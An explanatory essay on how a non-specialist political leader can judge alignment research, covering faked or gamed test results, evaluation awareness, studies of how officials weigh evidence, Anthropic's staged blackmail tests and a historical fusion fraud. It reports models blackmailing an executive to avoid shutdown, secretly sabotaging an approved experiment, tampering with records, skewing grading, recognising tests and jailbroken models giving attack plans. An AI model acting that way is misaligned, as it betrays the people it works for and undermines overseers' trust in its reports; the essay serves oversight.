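# Alignment research outputs a non-expert political leader could judge

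## What a non-specialist leader can check in alignment research

In AI research, alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. A system that does not do so is misaligned. A coding assistant that deletes a program's tests because it cannot get the program to pass them is a minor case. A system that hid its actions from its supervisors would be a far more serious one, particularly if it also wrote most of its developer's software.

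The difficulty comes from how developers build these systems. Nobody writes out the rules by which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents) answers a question. Developers train it: software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its answers score well on examples and ratings. The developers choose the examples and the ratings, and afterwards they have to find out what they have made. Alignment researchers try to find out, and to correct what they find. Their work yields seven kinds of output:

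- demonstrations of failure, in which researchers construct a situation where a system misbehaves and publish what it did
- incident records, which document harm or near-harm that a system caused outside a test
- test scores, the results of evaluations (structured tests of an AI system that yield a score or a rate)
- claimed fixes, meaning training methods or safeguards whose inventors report that they reduce some bad behaviour
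- findings about a model's internals, which come from interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations
- safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use
- theorems, mathematical proofs that a method has some property under stated assumptions

The person who has to act on alignment research is often a political leader, such as a president, a minister or the chair of a budget committee, who can approve, stop or fund AI development but cannot assess the technical work. Such a leader rarely sees the research, only a summary, usually written by someone who wants a particular decision. Research outputs differ greatly in what the leader can judge directly, what he has to take on trust, and how a subordinate could fake them.

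### Legible, checkable and hard to fake

People who call evidence "clear" or "solid" may mean that it is legible, checkable, or hard to fake. An output is legible if a non-specialist can understand what it shows and why it matters. It is checkable if someone who does not trust the author can confirm or refute it. It is hard to fake if it would be difficult or impossible to produce when the claim it supports is false.

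How easily a leader can understand an alignment result often doesn't match how hard the result is to fake. Any politician can understand a video of an AI system threatening an engineer, but a competent prankster could produce one in an afternoon by writing the threat into the system's instructions and cropping them out of the picture. Live demonstrations in older fields have deceived heads of state. A formal proof that a computer program has verified line by line is much harder to fake, because a hostile mathematician can rerun the verification and the program will reject any false step. But a politician who opens the file sees several thousand lines of symbols and has no idea whether the theorem concerns anything he cares about.

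A non-specialist can understand a score of 98% on a safety test only in the sense of knowing that 98 is close to 100. No outsider can confirm the score if the company that reports it shares neither the test questions nor the model.

It is easy to confuse claims that can be checked with claims that are hard to fake. Suppose a company releases a model for anyone to download and publishes its score on a public test. Any outsider can check the score by repeating the test, but the company could easily have invented it, and would risk being caught only once somebody did so. Now suppose instead that a company withdraws a profitable product and cites a danger it has found. Outsiders may be unable to confirm the danger, but the company would have little reason to give up revenue over a danger it had made up. A careful leader would still want the sales figures, in case the product was failing anyway.

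Checking also requires people who have the skill to do it, access to the system and no stake in the answer. A minister who cannot follow a proof can ask three mathematicians from rival institutions to read it. He then has to trust the readers instead of the author, which is an improvement as long as the author did not choose them.

### Whether leaders stop at the problems they can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, posted on the web forum LessWrong in November 2025, Wei Dai argues that how easily leaders can understand a safety problem affects what gets built. Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, assumes that company leaders and government policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while a safety problem they understand appears to be unsolved. Dai also assumes they are quite likely to go ahead when the unsolved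 problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot that everyone shares.

Wei Dai argues from these premises that solving a legible problem removes one of a leader's reasons to wait, so deployment comes sooner and less time remains for the problems that leaders wouldn't have waited for. Work on highly legible problems may therefore do little to avoid catastrophe, or even do harm, while making an obscure problem understandable to leaders is almost as good as solving it. Asked for examples of legible problems, Wei Dai named AI systems that express a desire for human extinction and systems that help with bioweapons on demand. Examples of illegible problems were harder to give, because readers who don't understand a problem tend to dismiss it.

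For a leader, the premises matter more than the advice to researchers, and commenters on the forum disputed them. One doubted the first premise, which they called "the halt assumption", arguing that alignment problems plainly remain unsolved and nobody powerful is stopping. The commenter's example was Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which in July 2025 praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. About a week later, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another commenter expected leaders under competitive pressure to deploy a system even if researchers could plainly show them that it carried a 20% chance of catastrophe.

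Wei Dai answered a similar objection by narrowing the claim from "legible problems" to "problems that are actually likely to gate deployment". The reasoning still holds, but it now covers only problems that would in fact stop a launch, and how many there are is an open empirical question. The Grok case is a single purchase, and we don't know whether the officials who signed the contract weighed the incident and accepted it or never considered it. Still, it is enough to rule out the view that a leader who understands a failure will act on it. Understanding the failure gives him the chance to stop, but whether he does depends on what he would lose by stopping.

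Another exchange under the post distinguishes four reasons a leader might miss a problem. The problem may affect only future systems, take a long chain of unfamiliar ideas to explain, depend on correcting something everyone wrongly assumes about present systems, or be emotionally or politically inconvenient. Better explanation helps with most of these, but it does little when the problem is inconvenient, because the leader could understand it but would prefer not to.

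Wei Dai suggested in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) that it might be more effective to convince decision-makers of the general fact that there are probably important safety problems neither they nor their advisers can see, so they should not base a consequential decision only on the visible ones. This seems right, but it applies to every system at all times. It gives a leader a reason for caution but no way to tell when he has been cautious enough, and anyone who wants a project stopped can cite it without evidence.

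### Why reports reach the leader bent

Subordinates have reasons to make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. False reassurance is evidence arranged to make an unsafe system look safe, usually to win approval to proceed. A company's product staff want to launch before a competitor does, and an agency that has spent two years on a programme does not want to report that its main system fails one time in ten. False alarm is evidence arranged to exaggerate a system's danger, usually to gain money or influence or to bring about a halt. A safety institute whose budget depends on the threat has this motive, and so does a firm whose rival is about to release something better.

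A team can present misleading results without lying. It can run ten versions of a test and report only the one that came out well. It can define "harmful" so narrowly that little qualifies, or so broadly that a rude joke does. Staff who sincerely believe in the project may do these things and think they are tidying up.

Exaggerated danger may go unexposed for longer than false reassurance. An unsafe system that wins approval may eventually fail in public, and people will then ask who signed the report. But if a false alarm stops a safe system from launching, nobody discovers that the alarm was false. The pressure towards false reassurance is still probably stronger wherever the person reporting also profits from the launch, and its exposure may come too late to help.

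AI adds a source of distortion that older technologies did not have, because a language model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. The cues can be slight, such as a company with an implausible name, a dilemma too neat for real life, or a file of incriminating e-mails left exactly where the model will look. A model that picks up such cues and behaves well only while they are present will pass even a test that people designed, ran and reported honestly. The leader's subordinates can then falsely reassure him without knowing it.

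### What faking does to the value of a test

A small calculation shows how much a leader loses to this. Every number in it is invented.

Suppose that a safe system passes a certain test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 5% of the time. Before the test, the leader thinks it equally likely that the system is safe or unsafe, so the odds of safety are 1 to 1. The rule for revising odds (Bayes' rule) is to multiply them by the ratio of the two pass rates:

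odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate if safe ÷ pass rate if unsafe)

This is an excellent test, with a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The odds become 19 to 1, so the leader's belief that the system is safe rises from 50% to 95%.

Now suppose that staff who want approval turn half of the failures of unsafe systems into passes. The pass rate for unsafe systems rises from 5% to 52.5%, because half of the 95% that used to fail now pass. Safe systems still pass 95% of the time. The ratio of the two pass rates drops to 0.95 ÷ 0.525, or about 1.8, so a pass should raise the leader's confidence that a system is safe only from 50% to 64%. If he doesn't know about the faking, he will still be 95% confident, and will think that one approved system in twenty is unsafe when more than one in three are.

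The damage sets in early, as other rates of faking show:

| Share of unsafe systems' failures that staff fake | Unsafe systems that pass | Factor by which a pass multiplies the odds of safety | Belief in safety after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19 | 95% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 6.6 | 87% |
| 25% | 28.8% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.8 | 64% |
| All | 100% | 0.95 | 49% |

Faking even one failure in ten removes about two thirds of the factor. A test report never contains the share in the left-hand column, so the leader has to estimate it from what he knows of the people, their motives and the chance that someone would catch them.

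More tests by the same staff help less than one would expect. Two independent honest passes would multiply the odds that a system is safe by 19 × 19 = 361. But suppose the staff cover up every failure for half of the unsafe systems and none for the other half. Then at least half of all unsafe systems pass however many tests there are, and the passes can never multiply the odds by more than 2. A leader who started at even odds could be at most 67% confident that the system is safe. One test by people outside the staff's control would help him more than any number of further tests by the staff.

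When staff who want approval hide failures, a reported failure is still stronger evidence than a reported pass, because they have no reason to invent one. If they report half of all failures as passes, unsafe systems still fail 47.5% of the time in the reports and safe ones 5%, so a reported failure multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by 9.5. If the staff want a halt instead, a reported pass is the stronger evidence. Should they report half of safe systems' passes as failures, a reported failure multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.8. A leader therefore learns more from a report that goes against the interests of the staff who wrote it, provided he has identified those interests correctly.

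The same calculation applies when staff are honest. If an unsafe model recognises half of the tests it would otherwise fail, and behaves safely in those, it also passes 52.5% of the time. A leader who sees only the pass rate can't tell evaluation awareness from dishonest staff.

### How politicians and officials handle evidence

The calculation assumes a leader who revises his beliefs correctly. Several research groups have tested experimentally whether real politicians and officials do. None of them used alignment research as the evidence, so applying their results to it is an inference, but the participants were the same sort of people reading the same sort of summary.

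The most encouraging results come from Brazil, where mayors control policy in areas such as primary schooling and local taxes. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) offered 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, the chance to buy the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials paid with lottery tickets from an allowance they had been given, giving up the equivalent of about $36 on average. They moved their estimates towards the findings, and further for larger studies, though suggestive calculations indicate that they responded less to sample size than Bayes' rule would predict. About a quarter did not change their estimates. In a second experiment, with 1,818 mayors attending a convention, the researchers invited a random group to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Attending raised the chance that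 a mayor's town was using such letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points. In the comparison group, 32% of towns were using them.

So leaders can want evidence and act on it. But reminder letters are cheap, almost nobody opposes them, and the invitation came through an association of municipalities the mayors trusted. A decision to delay an AI system a government has already praised in public has none of these advantages.

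For contested questions, an experiment in Denmark is the better guide. In November 2014, political scientists e-mailed all 2,445 of the country's city councillors, and 954 replied. The councillors saw a small table of how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with two schools, and had to pick the school that did better. The figures worked out to 84% satisfied at one school and 75% at the other. When the labels were A and B, roughly three in four councillors chose correctly. Other groups saw the same figures labelled "public" and "private", a choice that divides Danish local politics, and a parallel version used road maintenance. The share who chose correctly was between 84% and 98% among councillors whose existing views suited the right answer, but between 38% and 61% among those whose views conflicted with it most. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. The effect was statistically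 significant in three of the four comparisons, and a sample of ordinary Danes showed a bias of similar size.

The researchers then tested whether more evidence would help. Each councillor received one, three or five comparisons between a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors who liked that result and those who disliked it grew from 28 percentage points with one comparison to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from councillors who liked the result, who read the figures more accurately when given more comparisons. Those who disliked it barely improved. When the public provider was better, the pattern was similar but not statistically reliable.

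Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among their Brazilian officials and found little sign of it, though they warn that their data could not have detected a modest bias. The most likely explanation for the difference is the subject matter, since the Danes were answering a question on which their parties had long disagreed. If AI safety becomes a question of that kind, a leader's reading of a plain table of test results may depend on which result he hoped for, and adding more results will not correct that bias. Removing the system's name and maker might correct it, as the labels A and B did for the Danes.

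Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices, about a fifth of them government policymakers and the rest aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, then revised their estimates after seeing new results. They changed their estimates more when the results beat their expectations than when the results fell equally short. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a correct reasoner with the same starting beliefs would, with a margin of error 31% too narrow. Policymakers started with higher estimates and more confidence than researchers, though they reported less familiarity with the programmes. The groups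 did not differ significantly in their biases, so asking an expert may not correct a leader's own errors.

Vivalt and Coville also found that people responded better to uncertainty when they saw the number of cases than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval, the range statisticians usually give around an estimate. A safety summary could easily include the number of cases. "It failed 2 times in 40 tries" will probably help a minister more than "5%" followed by a range.

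The number of trials doesn't show whether a test was sound, and officials seem to pay less attention to soundness than to size. Nakajima (2021) gave American state and local education officials a choice between studies. They preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but were indifferent between experiments and observational studies. Researchers decide who gets the treatment in an experiment, but in an observational study people may have chosen for themselves, so the treated and untreated groups can differ for reasons unrelated to the treatment. This flaw can reverse a finding, and it isn't visible in the headline number. An alignment test has a similar flaw if the model recognises it as a test, and running it ten thousand times would make the report more impressive without fixing the flaw.

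A local expert's recommendation can outweigh a programme's estimated effect. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, report that policymakers would accept an estimated effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. That is more than the whole effect of most such programmes. Stories are also effective, at least at getting attention. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, e-mailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Compared with a plain description of the sender's organisation, expert information raised engagement by 28% and a story by 34%, too close to say which was more effective. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In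 shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The study measured engagement by whether people clicked a link or signed up for a webinar, and did not measure what the legislators came to believe.

Leaders will see more AI-written summaries of research as their staff use AI to do the reading. In a more recent experiment, reported in *GenAI*, Burlacu asked 813 Italian policymakers to choose between summaries that differed in cost, delivery time and author. They strongly disliked summaries written by AI alone, even allowing for savings in time and money, and preferred AI summaries reviewed by an expert to those written by either alone. They were also more willing to accept AI's involvement when the model was described as specifically validated for the task. But a subordinate can add that description to any report, even if nobody has validated the model.

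## A staged failure: Anthropic's blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 along with a system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. In one test the model worked at a fictional company and could read a set of e-mails. Some implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with another AI system. Others implied that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the system card's description of this test, the passage that drew most attention, in *Agentic Misalignment*. Axios brought the story to general readers within a day in *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025).

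A month later Anthropic published a fuller study of 16 models from several developers. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), researchers gave each model control of an e-mail account in a simulated company. This time the man with the secret was an executive called Kyle, who planned to shut the model down. The model could accept the shutdown or try to find a way round it. Blackmail was possible, but nobody suggested it. For part of the scoring, software ran a simple text search to check who had received the model's e-mail and whether it contained particular threatening words.

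Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported the top of the range, and the news site iAfrica gave rates for seven of the models:

| Model | Developer | Runs that ended in blackmail | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | original |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | original |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | original |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | original |
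| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% | adjusted |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% | adjusted |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% | adjusted |

Anthropic left o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because the two models misread the original prompts and made things up, so the last three rows are not strictly comparable with the first four. The rates still vary very widely, and some of the coverage did not convey this. The title of Harvey (2025), *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, does not distinguish a model with a 1% rate from one with a 96% rate.

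A politician can follow nearly all of this without help, because the e-mails and the threat are in ordinary English and everyone knows what blackmail is. But he has to trust that he has seen everything the model was given to read, that the run he is shown is typical, and that the percentages include every run. The hardest thing to take on trust is that the model's behavior in this script has some bearing on how it would behave in a real office.

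### A result meant for policymakers

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told Gideon Lewis-Kraus, a writer for The New Yorker, that the team ran the blackmail test to show policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people" new to the idea of misalignment (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The remark shows that the researchers wanted a result that would strike political leaders, so a leader shouldn't treat the result's vividness as a guide to how likely such behaviour is. But the remark isn't an admission of false alarm, because someone can choose an experiment for its effect on an audience and still report it accurately. Anthropic also had reasons both to play up the danger and to play it down. As a company with a reputation for caution, it gains when people take the danger seriously, but the worst score in the table belonged to the product it had launched a month earlier.

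On 22 April 2026 members of Congress saw a demonstration at least as vivid. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, brought laptops to a closed-door briefing on Capitol Hill. They ran "jailbroken" models, stripped of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. NCITE (2026) reported that members of Congress and students asked the models about attacks and explosives and got detailed answers. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one model for ways to kidnap a fellow member, and said afterwards that the reply took less than three seconds.

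The Romanian news agency Mediafax, drawing on a report in Politico, described another test from the same event. Researchers asked an ordinary model and one with its safeguards removed to plan an attack on the US 250th anniversary celebrations in Washington. The ordinary model refused, while the other produced step-by-step instructions. Representative Gabe Evans said afterwards that models without safeguards will even answer a question about how to build a nuclear bomb. His colleague August Pfluger said he found the session frightening because AI should have clear limits. Andrew Ogles, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, was struck by how many of the tools are readily available to anyone.

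These are all cases of misuse, in which a user has a harmful aim and the model does what they ask. In the blackmail test, nobody had a harmful aim, and the model acted against the people it was working for.

A politician could easily miss the difference, because both events involve alarming text from an AI system and people describe both as failures of "guardrails". Pfluger could just as easily have concluded from the blackmail test that AI should have clear limits. But the two problems need very different remedies. Restricting access to models stripped of their safeguards might make it harder for a kidnapper to get help, but it would do nothing to stop an office assistant that still has all its safeguards from threatening an executive.

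*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study, tested an AI agent on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company and wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records for him in 13 of 20 runs, which the researchers call harmful compliance. In another run it went behind his back, passed information from his files to a lawyer, and warned investors after he had told it to stop, which they call agentic misalignment. Training the model to obey its user more closely would probably reduce agentic misalignment but increase harmful compliance.

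In May 2026, Anthropic executives showed members of the same House committee how Mythos, a model known for its hacking skills, finds and reasons through weaknesses in software, according to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). A member who attended both this demonstration and the earlier one would have seen models that obeyed too readily and a model with a dangerous skill, but not a model that defied the people in charge of it.

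The April session was in one way better evidence for a layman than the blackmail study, because members typed their own questions, which makes it hard for an organiser to script the answers. But they still had no way to judge whether the answers were any good. A kidnapping plan that appears in three seconds may be of little use to a kidnapper.

### Whether the script proves anything

The best-known criticism of such experiments comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), compared research on scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people concluded that apes could form new phrases. The psychologist Herb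 Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He saw on the tapes that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim, whose famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in the AI work: striking anecdotes, few control conditions, and no agreed account of what would count as scheming. They object that the blackmail script put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to meet its goal. The result therefore gives little idea of how often models would do this in a less contrived setting. Such stories also lose details as they spread. In 2023 the press reported that GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a test designed to keep out robots. Few of those reports mentioned that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit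 and done the web browsing for the model.

A researcher who had worked on the blackmail study replied online, agreeing that control conditions are essential for measuring how likely a model is to misbehave, because researchers can get almost any behaviour out of a model by asking for it. But the researcher said the study was red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures in a finished product. Red-teamers try to refute the claim that a model always behaves as its developer specifies, which takes only a single counterexample. The researcher also objected to the suggestion that the team had admitted the study's artificiality only in supplementary material, since it was prominent in everything they published about the study.

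The two sides are mostly talking about different claims. If a company tells a minister that its model would never threaten a user, one genuine transcript of a threat proves it wrong, however odd the circumstances. If an adviser tells the minister that AI assistants are likely to blackmail their employers, the 96% doesn't support him, because it covers only half of the calculation:

blackmail in ordinary use = share of situations that resemble the test × rate of blackmail in those situations

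The experiment estimates the second factor. If one AI office assistant in a million (an invented figure) ever faced replacement while knowing a compromising secret, a 96% blackmail rate would mean about one case per million assistants. That could be alarming if companies run hundreds of millions of them. But a staged test can't estimate the first factor, and only records of what happens outside tests can begin to do so.

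### Searching until a model fails

Someone who wants to raise a false alarm can do it without forging a transcript, by writing scripts until one makes a model do something terrible and then publishing only that one. Suppose a model behaves alarmingly in one script out of every hundred. A team that tries 300 unrelated scripts has a 95% chance of finding at least one such failure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

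Repeating the successful script doesn't solve this. If the model commits blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, the script reliably produces blackmail, but it may still be the only one of several hundred that does. Summaries usually give the number of runs but not the number of scripts tried.

Lynch and colleagues say openly that they searched for failures. They devised simulated workplaces in which a failure would do harm, revised them by testing them on particular models, and kept the most revealing transcripts. In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid an unauthorised action once. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, although most sometimes interfered openly.

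The authors warn readers not to treat this as a ranking. They developed the scenario largely by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of Anthropic's own models, and a different version might have made other models fail. Small changes to a script can matter a lot. In another scenario, about leaking confidential information, Claude Opus 4.5 leaked more often in earlier versions that had a more active human character. The small number of runs adds uncertainty too. By the authors' statistical method, a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

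A leader should notice that two of the five authors work for Anthropic and that a competitor's model did worst in this scenario. In the authors' favour, they published every transcript from these scenarios, and Anthropic's models did badly in another experiment in the same report.

GPT-5.5 scored the sabotage scenario in that experiment, and AI graders are now common in such work. The researchers gave several AI graders 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always no. When told that this answer would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 86% of 90 attempts. Reversing the stated consequence lowered the figure to 17%. A stricter definition of following instructions cut the 86% to 7%, partly because the model then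 often declined to answer. Graders from other developers made far fewer errors, though the researchers had picked transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to care about. A leader who relies on a count of failures also relies on the grader, which someone on his staff could check by reading 20 transcripts picked at random.

### Training until it passes

A developer can also use a public test to give false reassurance. It can train its next model on similar cases until the failure disappears, and a leader who remembers the blackmail headlines will take the new score to mean the problem is fixed.

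According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has committed blackmail in this test. Newer models from other companies have improved too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on a prompting method meant to improve ethical reasoning, reran two of the published scripts, one on blackmail and one on corporate espionage. Every model refused the espionage. In the blackmail script, some answers hit the length limit, but those were also refusals in progress. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

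The run of perfect scores could reflect better behaviour or familiarity with the test. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, the first model in the run, it withheld the full results for this family of tests. According to the system card, which Willison quoted, the model had often said in all three scenarios that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency.

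Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment that helps to separate the two explanations. Researchers suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to recognising a test, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. So recognising the test accounted for some of the good behaviour, but probably not most of it, since 7% is still far below Opus 4's rate of 96%. Suppressing that activity may also have had other effects on the model.

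Anthropic has also measured what happens when a developer trains on near-copies of the test. Its researchers started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three staged temptations, one of them the blackmail script. Training it on examples in which the model declined similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. They then trained the model on quite different material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

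The important point for a leader is that two models can score the same on the blackmail test and behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on simulated temptations, but misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. A misleading score like this can result without any intent to deceive, when a team does its job by training against a failure it knows about.

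### What a leader could ask for

A leader should first ask how many scenarios the team tried, including those it abandoned. The answer is easy to understand but hard to verify, because a team that hides its failed scripts can also hide how many there were. Requiring the team to register its plan with an outsider before it starts helps.

The full prompts are easier to check. They would expose the crudest way to fake the result, a hidden instruction to make threats, and show how strongly the wording pushes the model towards blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues quote an experiment by other researchers in which the prompt told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that "Nothing else matters". A minister needs no technical training to see that such wording weakens any claim that the model misbehaved unprompted. He can also ask for a control run with the same e-mails but without the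 threat of replacement. If the model still blackmails Kyle in that run, self-preservation isn't the explanation.

The most useful request is for a new scenario, written by someone who doesn't work for the developer and kept secret until the day of the test. This guards against both kinds of gaming, since the developer can't have trained on the scenario and the critic can't have picked it from hundreds. The writer should also have no stake in the result and commit to reporting it whatever it is. The leader or one of his staff could attend and read the e-mails as the model sends them.

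The leader would learn more from a failure on a fresh scenario than from a pass, because a model that passes may have recognised that it was being tested. Each scenario can also be used only a few times, since its details will leak or be published and developers can then train on it. If the leader wants the result before a model goes on sale, the outside tester needs early access, which only the developer can give.

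## Demonstrations that deceived heads of state: Argentine fusion and French oil detection

Watching a test in person protects a leader only if someone other than the claimant chooses the test. In two well-documented cases from the last century, the Argentine government and France's state oil company paid for machines that did not work. Each inventor had designed the demonstrations himself and kept out the people who might have exposed their flaws.

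### Fusion on Huemul Island

Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist, arrived in Argentina under a false name in August 1948, when President Juan Perón's government was recruiting German-speaking scientists and engineers. Eight days later Kurt Tank, an aircraft designer already working for Perón, introduced Richter to the president. Richter promised a machine that would produce practically unlimited power from nuclear fusion, the joining of light atoms that makes the sun shine. No country had yet achieved controlled fusion or exploded a fusion bomb. Perón said afterwards that Richter had needed only half an hour to teach him "all the secrets of nuclear physics".

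Richter started work at Tank's site in Córdoba. When a fire destroyed some of his equipment in early 1949, he blamed saboteurs and demanded a place safe from spies. Perón asked Colonel Enrique González, an old ally from the army, to find one. González picked Huemul, an island in a Patagonian lake, and construction there used so much brick and cement that the country ran short of both. In May 1950 Perón founded a national atomic energy commission that might have checked Richter's work, but he made Richter one of its three leaders, alongside himself as president.

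Richter fed lithium and hydrogen into a concrete cylinder two metres wide and passed an electric arc through them. A spectrograph photographed the arc's light, and Richter calculated the temperature from the width of the spectral lines, which broaden as atoms move faster. Geiger counters were supposed to detect radiation from the fusion. A layman on the island would have seen a flash and a row of counters reacting to it, and would have had to take on trust that fusion was the cause.

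Richter claimed success on 16 February 1951 and repeated the run for members of the commission. A week later, one of his technicians suggested that the spectrograph's photographic plate had accidentally tilted during preparation, which could explain the reading. Richter refused to run the experiment again and soon had the reactor dismantled to make way for a new design.

On 24 March Perón told the world's press that Argentina had achieved "the controlled liberation of atomic energy". He promised that energy would be sold in half-litre bottles, like milk, according to *Proyecto Huemul*, a history by ITER, the international fusion project in France. Two weeks after the announcement he gave Richter a gold medal. TIME reported that Perón then took charge of the whole island programme by decree.

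Most foreign physicists did not believe Richter's claim. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pointed out that he had explained how he measured the temperature but had not said what it was. Hans Thirring, who directed Vienna's institute for theoretical physics, put the chances at 99 to 1 that the event had happened only in the imagination of "a crank or a fraud". But these physicists were judging from newspaper reports. British researchers thought fusion on a very small scale was possible, and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence said people should make every effort to find out whether the claim was true. But Richter would not show his reactors even to Cornelis Bakker, a leading Dutch physicist who visited with Perón's approval, and reporters who reached the island could not enter the buildings.

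### The review Perón rejected and the one he accepted

Argentina had physicists who could have examined the machine, but Perón had driven more than a thousand professors out of the universities. Mayo (2004), in *More on the Value of Ronald Richter’s Work*, recalls that political disagreements made Perón reluctant to consult the country's leading physicists, such as Enrique Gaviola. Gaviola offered his services only as a "member of Richter's firing squad". Richter also refused to train Argentine students, according to ANCEFN, the national academy of sciences, so the laboratory had no trainees who might have questioned his work.

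The first official review did not stop the project. *La Armada en el amanecer nuclear argentino* (Puglisi, 2013), a history of the navy's role in Argentine nuclear research, describes how González grew uneasy about the lack of results and set up a commission. Its members included the physicists Teófilo Isnardi and José Collo, and they expressed serious doubts. But Perón distrusted the two physicists because they opposed his regime. In early 1952 González told Perón to choose between him and Richter, and Perón let González go.

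Pedro Iraolagoitía, a navy captain who had been Perón's aide, succeeded González. He too began to complain about Richter, and persuaded Perón to order another inquiry. The government called home José Antonio Balseiro, a 33-year-old physicist on a scholarship in Manchester. He joined a five-man team that also included Iraolagoitía, a priest and two engineers. The team watched Richter demonstrate his machine from 5 to 8 September 1952.

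Balseiro calculated that fusion would need about 40 million kelvin, but the centre of the arc could reach 100,000 at most, which was 400 times too low. Richter's own counters showed strong activity whenever the arc was on, even with no fuel in the machine, while the team's counters showed little throughout.

Mario Báncora, one of the engineers, explained why Richter's counters reacted. His report identified the apparatus as a "singing arc", a circuit that engineers had known for about 50 years and used in early radio transmitters (passage translated in *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive*, Luzuriaga, 2005). The arc gives off ultraviolet light and strong electromagnetic disturbances, which can set off a Geiger counter. Báncora built one in his own laboratory, and a counter a metre and a half away responded just as Richter's had.

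Báncora also accounted for the stronger response of Richter's counters when he added hydrogen. Hydrogen cools this kind of arc and makes it oscillate faster, and Báncora attributed the stronger response to the higher frequency. One would also expect a stronger response if the hydrogen was fusing, so a layman who sensibly asked Richter to vary the amount of hydrogen might have come away more convinced.

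Richter replied to the findings, but two more physicists, Richard Gans and Antonio Rodríguez, reviewed both sides and rejected his answer. On 22 November soldiers occupied the island and found that many of the instruments were not connected to anything. Physics Today's *End of a Project* (1953) relayed an unconfirmed report that all 300 workers had lost their jobs and that the government had arrested Richter.

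Whether Richter was a swindler is still disputed. The unconnected instruments suggest that he was, but Luzuriaga notes that Richter never followed up his early results and concludes that he had deceived himself. The distinction made little difference to Perón, because a sincere inventor who refuses to repeat his experiment can mislead a president as badly as a dishonest one.

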